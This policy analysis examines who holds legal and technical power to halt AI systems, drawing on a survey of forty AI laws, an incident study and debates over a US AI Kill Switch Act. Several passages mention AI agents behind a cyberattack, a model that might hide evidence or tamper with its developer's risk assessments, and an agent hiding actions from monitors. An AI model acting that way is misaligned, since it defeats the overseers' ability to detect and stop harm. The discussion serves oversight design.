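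A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). An earlier summary defined superintelligence as systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that are capable enough to dominate humans. The first part is so broad that developers and regulators would probably disagree about which models it covered.

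### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez chose instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services, plus the technical standards and company policies that operate alongside them. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only prohibit an output, such as a deepfake. He does not claim to cover every country.

For each instrument, he recorded whether it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires a built-in ability to halt. He also recorded whether the halt would affect a running system, a service or its use, a product's availability on the market, or a decision to develop or deploy a model. He did not count measures against a single user, because the system keeps running for everyone else.

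Seven of the forty laws and bills contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, Korea's two framework acts, Vietnam's AI law, China's separate rules on generative AI and human-like AI, and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act apply to a system in operation.

The proportion depends partly on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem, and none of them requires the operator to end a conversation. Counting them as one would give seven out of 28, or a quarter. But the seven include the newer Korean act, which Perez counted because an order to end a violation might force a company to stop its service, and the Californian act, which is about labels. Without those two, five would remain.

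Leaving out general laws affects the survey more, because governments often stop AI systems under laws written for other purposes. In Perez's study of AI incidents, agencies or other executive bodies ordered 58 of the 241 stops and courts ordered 41. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro. The survey therefore shows that AI-specific laws provide little power to stop a system, but it understates the power governments have under all their laws.

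In 632 of that study's incidents, a stop would have been possible if a missing element had been in place. Perez classified that element as legal authority in 506 of them, though this number depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. For agents, the missing element was usually technology, so a law that gave officials authority would do little unless it also made companies build the means to stop them.

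The table groups the main laws and bills by the layer they apply to. None of the instruments in force that Perez examined covers the servers, chips or power supply. A proposed British amendment concerns shutting down data centres, but Britain had no binding AI statute in July 2026.

| Layer reached | Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who can order whom | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and model | California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers and some cluster operators would have had to be able to shut down | For developers, conditions they stated in advance |
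| Model | EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | European Commission orders the model's provider | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Model | FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Commerce Secretary orders the developer | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Model | AI Emergency Button Act | Senate bill, blocked in September | Company decides for itself | Company's own judgement |
| Model, API and user accounts | AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, in committee | Homeland Security Secretary orders a covered company | Listed incident outside testing |
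| Application | EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 | In force, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later | National regulator orders the responsible company | Breach of the rules, or a risk despite compliance |
| Application | Korea, Article 60 | In force | Head of any central agency orders a developer, provider or user | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Application | Korea, Framework Act on AI | In force | Science minister orders the company | Breach found by an investigation |
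| Application | Vietnam, AI law | In force | State agency orders the developer or provider | Serious incident |
| Application | China, rules of 2023 and 2026 | In force | Regulators order the service's provider | Refusal to correct a violation; under the 2023 rules, also serious circumstances |
| Application | California AI Transparency Act | In force | Developer revokes a customer's licence; attorney general can sue | Customer disables labelling |

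None of the seven binding instruments fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. No instrument in the survey provides for a halt at several sites at once, which the insurer's cloud service would have needed. The EU AI Act specifies whom each company must notify but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

Perez found only a partial requirement to preserve evidence, China's rule that providers store the relevant records. The AI Kill Switch Act would also protect the weights. Neither the Act nor any of the seven sets out what a company must show before a stopped system can run again. In June, the Commerce Department and Anthropic had to negotiate those conditions while the models were offline.

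## Who should hold the power to stop

Most laws give officials no clear power to stop a running AI system, but people do sometimes stop harmful ones. Looking at who has done so is a useful way to start deciding who should have the power.

### Who stops harmful systems now

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of reported AI harms, maintained by a nonprofit. Perez took 1,400 of its incidents and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify each one using the database's summary and up to eight reports. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. When the models disagreed, he decided the case himself or applied rules he had registered in advance.

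His definition of a stop is strict. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after it began producing racist messages, and that counts. In the same year a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but that does not count, because the harm was already over. By this test, nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. The other 241 divide as follows:

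| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or another executive body | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider that cut the system off | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Automatic cut-offs, the closest thing to what most people mean by a kill switch, were the rarest kind of stop. Agencies and courts together stopped systems 99 times, more often than companies withdrew their own.

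Perez also asked whether a stop would have been possible in the 972 cases without one, and he classified none as impossible in principle. In 340 cases, somebody had the means to stop the system but did not use them. Of the other 632, 506 lacked legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. Authority was the missing element in 92% of the cases of economic harm but only 20% of those of physical harm. Of the 35 cases involving agents, 5 lacked authority and 30 lacked the technology.

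These feasibility figures are much less reliable than the count of who stopped what. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models gave the same answer on feasibility in only 60% of incidents (Cohen's kappa 0.32), compared with 80% on the type of stop. This is partly a problem of definition. In 273 of the 972 cases, the models disagreed about whether a stop was available or missing when a company could switch off its own system but no law obliged it to.

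The division between law and technology is even less reliable, because of his rule that deepfakes count as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases, and without them the legal share falls from 80% to 58%. The database also contains mostly reported harms, so it is likely to miss stops that worked quietly and early. The 80% is therefore a poor estimate of how often attempts to stop AI fail. The finding about agents does not depend on the deepfake rule in the same way, though it is based on only 35 cases. It suggests that giving an official the authority to stop an agent will achieve little unless somebody also builds the means to stop it.

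### The companies that run the system

*Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, describes the basic dilemma over who should hold the red button. Giving it to the state would grant the state very serious power over private companies' systems, while giving it to developers would leave the last safeguard with firms racing one another to build more powerful models.

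Developers know their systems best and can stop them fastest. They designed the tests, they can read the logs of the models they host, and OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a research job in 35 seconds. But they have worse incentives to use that power. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams. A long pause would reduce the company's income but not most of those bills, and the article predicts that a planned sale of shares to the public will add to the pressure.

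However, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training in 2026, at considerable expense. Most of these stops affected research or unreleased models. Withdrawing a product that customers are paying for is harder, and according to the government, Anthropic refused to do so in June. A developer that stops alone also loses ground to its competitors, which may be why Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants more government policy in this area. He told the BBC that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

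Developers' knowledge may also get worse as models improve. Perez notes a warning in Anthropic's own safety policy that AI systems might come to do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and might be good at hiding evidence. Anthropic's response is to require very high standards of evidence. Perez considers that a poor defence against a system that can tamper with the evidence, and he is right unless the developer also has records that the system cannot access.

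A compute provider knows far less about what a model is doing, and it usually has to suspend a whole account to stop it. It can also have conflicts of interest, as Amazon did in June. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis points out that Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Even if Amazon's concern was sincere, the authority to take Fable 5 off every cloud would have let a competitor rule on its own complaint. Except in emergencies on its own machines, a compute provider is better suited to carrying out someone else's order.

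### A government agency

Aviation provides the best precedent for giving this power to a public agency. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. The FAA didn't need a court's permission, and its order covered every American operator at once. But it was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act. China had grounded the plane two days earlier and Europe one day earlier. A public agency can be slow even when it has clear authority, so it helps if someone else can act first.

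The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act want a similar power for Homeland Security. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu calls for "clear authority and process" and complains that the Commerce Department had to invoke export law "awkwardly" in June. He presents the power as an alternative to slowing AI down. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, he and Brett Guthrie, a Republican, support a shutdown capability and reject a general slowdown.

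Some developers also accept that government should have the power to stop a model. Days before the June order, Dario Amodei argued in an essay, which Rozenshtein quotes, that government should be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress has to set standards and a procedure.

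Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he doubts that officials could act quickly enough to end a cyberattack. The Hugging Face incident supports his doubt. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had announced it, and by then the attack was over. His objection is weaker when a danger lasts for weeks, or when a company has shut down most copies of a model but missed some.

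Thierer also expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to exceed it. That can happen, but the Kiteworks survey suggests that many organisations are currently below any sensible minimum. He adds that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the bill could put American companies at a disadvantage. That disadvantage would matter more if the duty were expensive, but a developer that hosts its own model already has most of the controls the bill requires.

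His strongest objection is that the power could be abused. A mandatory switch over an information technology could be used to suppress speech, and such fears helped to defeat a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010. An official who resents a company could also find a security reason to switch off its product. The government's treatment of Anthropic suggests that the risk of abuse is real. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found that the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company was probably unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment.

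Refusing to pass a law would not remove that danger. In June the Commerce Department took two models offline with a letter under export law, without a published standard or a deadline. A statute that required reasons, a time limit and quick review would give a vindictive official less room, provided it also closed the export-law route. In *Locked Down*, Leicht considers growing state control over frontier AI inevitable and therefore wants security measures that distribute some power as well as concentrating it.

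An opinion article in CyberScoop compares the bill to the Clipper chip and argues that a mandated switch is a weakness attackers could exploit. It proposes mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability instead. These measures would prevent some incidents but would not stop one already under way. The Clipper comparison fits a remote switch inside a chip better than it fits this bill, under which officials would send an order to the developer, which would operate its own controls. Forged orders are still a danger, so the developer would need a reliable way to verify who sent them.

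The agency also needs a test for when to act. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two. Officials could stop a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or they could stop any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass of Fable 5 would not justify a stop under the first test, but it might under the second. The first test keeps stops rare, but officials need current knowledge of models worldwide to apply it, and Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, questions whether agencies have that knowledge. He expects agencies to drift towards the second test because it is easier to apply. There is also a serious argument for the second test, which is that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread.

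Lawmakers could use both tests. A dangerous ability might justify a stop of a few days, while a longer stop would require proof that the model adds something new. Either way, companies would need to know the standard beforehand. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes how refineries and chemical plants use instruments that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. People agree on those conditions in advance, so they don't have to argue about them during an emergency. The US already tests frontier models before release, but Hoefer points out that the government has published no rule linking a test result to a restriction. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) likewise finds that who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified all remain "dangerously unclear".

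A government can also acquire a narrower right as a customer. In September Oregon's governor ordered safeguards for the state's purchases of AI, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. A contract that included a kill switch would let the state stop its own use of a system without giving it power over anyone else's.

### Courts and independent bodies

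A judge has no revenue to protect and is harder to pressure than an agency head. But courts generally wait for someone to bring a case, and they learn about the technology from the parties. They can issue emergency orders quickly, as American judges have done against botnets (networks of hijacked computers), though investigators first had to work out which machines to name. Courts may also decline to act. Defendants challenged the accuracy and racial skew of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a person will reoffend, and the courts that heard the cases let its use continue.

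Courts are more useful for reviewing stops that others have ordered, though even this has limits. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension, partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this was not contempt. By one estimate, deepwater permits fell by about 71%. A law on stopping AI could forbid an agency to reissue a cancelled order without new evidence.

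Independent evaluators could combine technical knowledge with some distance from the developer. In September Amodei proposed placing them inside frontier laboratories, with the same access as employees and a right to publish what they find. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI followed. But the arrangement is voluntary, so it depends on the companies' continued consent, and the right to publish doesn't give evaluators the power to stop a system.

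Official bodies of this kind have little more power. The EU's scientific panel can formally warn the AI Office about a general-purpose model, but it cannot force a developer to grant access or make the Commission act. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state may approve up to five organisations to verify that models meet risk standards. This verification would also be voluntary. Perez would give outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models and test methods, to contest the developer's findings and to get an answer from the regulator. These rights would not include the power to halt a system, which seems wise while nobody has settled who would supervise the evaluators. Evaluators could still trigger a decision that an agency would have to make and explain.

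### Sharing the key

Since each candidate has a different weakness, lawmakers could require several of them to decide together. Suppose a developer, an agency and an independent evaluator share the power to stop a model. Each fails to vote for a stop in 10% of real emergencies and votes for one in 2% of false alarms. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the three make their mistakes independently.

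| Who must agree | Real emergencies missed | False alarms that cause a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, acting alone | 10% | 2% |
| Any one of the three | 0.1³ = 0.1% | 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% |
| Any two of the three | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% | 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12% |
| All three | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% | 0.02³ = 0.0008% |

If any one of three holders can order a stop, the group almost never misses an emergency, but it stops the system wrongly almost three times as often as a single holder would. If all three must agree, a wrongful stop is nearly impossible, but the group misses more than a quarter of real emergencies. Requiring two of the three to agree leads to fewer missed emergencies and fewer wrongful stops than relying on a single holder.

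In practice, the holders' mistakes would be correlated. Perez observes that developers design the tests, interpret the results and shape what outsiders may examine. If an agent hides its actions from the developer's monitors, the agency and the evaluator will probably see nothing either. The holders may also depend on one another for money or access, as Amazon and Anthropic do. One alarming but mistaken report may also convince all three.

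Suppose instead that half of each holder's failures have a common cause, so that all three miss the danger together in 5% of emergencies. Each still fails 10% of the time overall. Under the any-one rule, the group misses 5% of emergencies instead of 0.1%. Under the two-of-three rule, it misses 5.8% instead of 2.8%. Adding more holders would barely help, because they would all rely on the same faulty evidence. Giving one of them its own source of evidence, such as reports from deployers or direct access to the logs, would help much more.

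The number of holders who must agree can also depend on how long the stop lasts. Any one holder might order a stop of, for example, 72 hours, but two would have to agree to extend it. Most mistaken stops would then be short, and one holder could still act quickly. This suits a chatbot or a coding assistant. If a hospital needs a system every hour, even a short mistaken stop could do harm, so a stop should be possible only when a fallback is ready.

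### Stopping at several sites

Letting more people order a stop makes a stop more likely, but requiring more companies to carry it out makes it less likely. If three companies each run a necessary part of a shutdown and each independently fails 10% of the time, the shutdown is completed in only about 73% of cases (0.9³).

Perez directs his reform mainly at this second problem. He would require anyone who controls a point where an agent can be halted to maintain the ability to halt it there, and to use that ability when ordered. Before deployment, all the companies involved would agree on a binding plan for halting the agent together. He cites the Conficker worm, which began to spread in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers voluntarily worked together against it, and a participant later recalled that the coalition could not force its members to do anything because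 they would have quit.

He would also let the agency that oversees a system give emergency orders to compute providers, model-hosting services and the gateways that connect agents to their tools. The harm would have to be serious and imminent. Each order would:

- identify the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users;
- give reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary;
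- state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them;
- be open to prompt review.

The expiry rule addresses much of Thierer's worry about abuse, because an agency would have to justify a long stop repeatedly. It also creates a smaller risk that a dangerous system will restart because an official missed a deadline. A law could reduce that risk by requiring the company to give notice before it restarts the system.

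Perez would strengthen deployers' position so that the decision does not depend on the developer's account alone. Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that finds a serious fault must tell the system's provider before it tells the regulator. He would have the hospital tell both at the same time, and he would give it access to the provider's test records. If a deployer presented credible evidence, the regulator would have to investigate and decide within a fixed period.

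He assumes that some stops will fail, and his last group of measures prepares for that. Physical equipment under an agent's control would have a manual stop that anyone present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without the AI system. The law would delay certain actions before they became final, for example by holding a large transfer before settlement. Unlike the rest of the plan, these measures limit the damage even if everyone who holds the power to stop a system makes the wrong decision.

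Perez does not say how long an emergency order should last or how far a stop order should extend beyond national borders, the question that matters most to users abroad. The United States also has no agency that clearly oversees AI systems.

### A switch in another country

The June order showed foreign users that a foreign government could switch off their AI service. Rostoum argues that Washington has made access to AI a tool of foreign policy, which it can use unilaterally, with immediate worldwide effect and no meaningful recourse for allies. Mondaq makes the same point about Britain, where reliance on American providers puts both national security and the wider economy at risk.

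European governments have their own powers to stop AI systems, but they cannot use them to restore a system that another government has stopped. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model from the EU market. It could not have made Anthropic restore Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic would have had to defy its own government. Britain's Export Control Act 2002 might cover AI, but its main purpose is to keep risky British technology from leaving the country, so it would not help a British company that has lost access to an American service.

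European users can reduce their dependence by changing where the model runs and who holds the weights. Suppose a hospital in France is choosing among four arrangements:

| How the hospital gets its model | What a US order could end | Who in Europe could stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| American model on American servers | The whole service | The hospital, for itself; a regulator, by ordering the developer |
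| The same model on an American company's servers in France | The whole service, since the company must obey wherever its servers are | The same parties, and whoever controls the building or its power |
| Closed American weights on the hospital's own servers, under licence | Updates, support and possibly the licence; the copy too, if the developer kept remote access | The hospital, or a regulator that orders it to act |
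| Open-weight model on the hospital's own servers | New American versions, but not the existing copy | The hospital, or a regulator that orders it to act |

The second arrangement gives the least protection for its price. A data centre near Paris may satisfy rules about where patient records are kept, but the American company that runs it is still subject to orders from the US government. The third arrangement gives more protection, if the hospital can get it. According to Rozenshtein, US export law covers weights more clearly than any other part of a model, so the government could refuse to let them leave the country.

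Only the fourth arrangement removes the American power to switch off a model already in use. The hospital then takes on all the security work that a supplier would otherwise share, and it still needs chips. If new chips ever require periodic licences from an American authority, that power will return at the infrastructure layer. With an open model from China, the hospital would still depend on a foreign supplier for new versions.

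Local copies would give Europe independence from Washington's decisions, but without central control, European governments would find it harder to stop a dangerous model quickly. A regulator can deal with one company if 500 hospitals use the same hosted service, but if each hospital runs its own copy, the regulator has to find and persuade 500 operators, and the developer can't help.

American officials have their own reason to care about this, because unexplained orders could lead foreign customers to switch to Chinese systems, which US export controls do not cover. Each order would then leave the US able to stop fewer of the systems in use. Rostoum expects Chinese systems, many of which have fewer safeguards, to match Fable 5 within months. Congress could make customers less likely to switch by requiring the government to notify allied governments before an order takes effect, except in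 the most urgent cases, and by letting foreign customers challenge orders in court.
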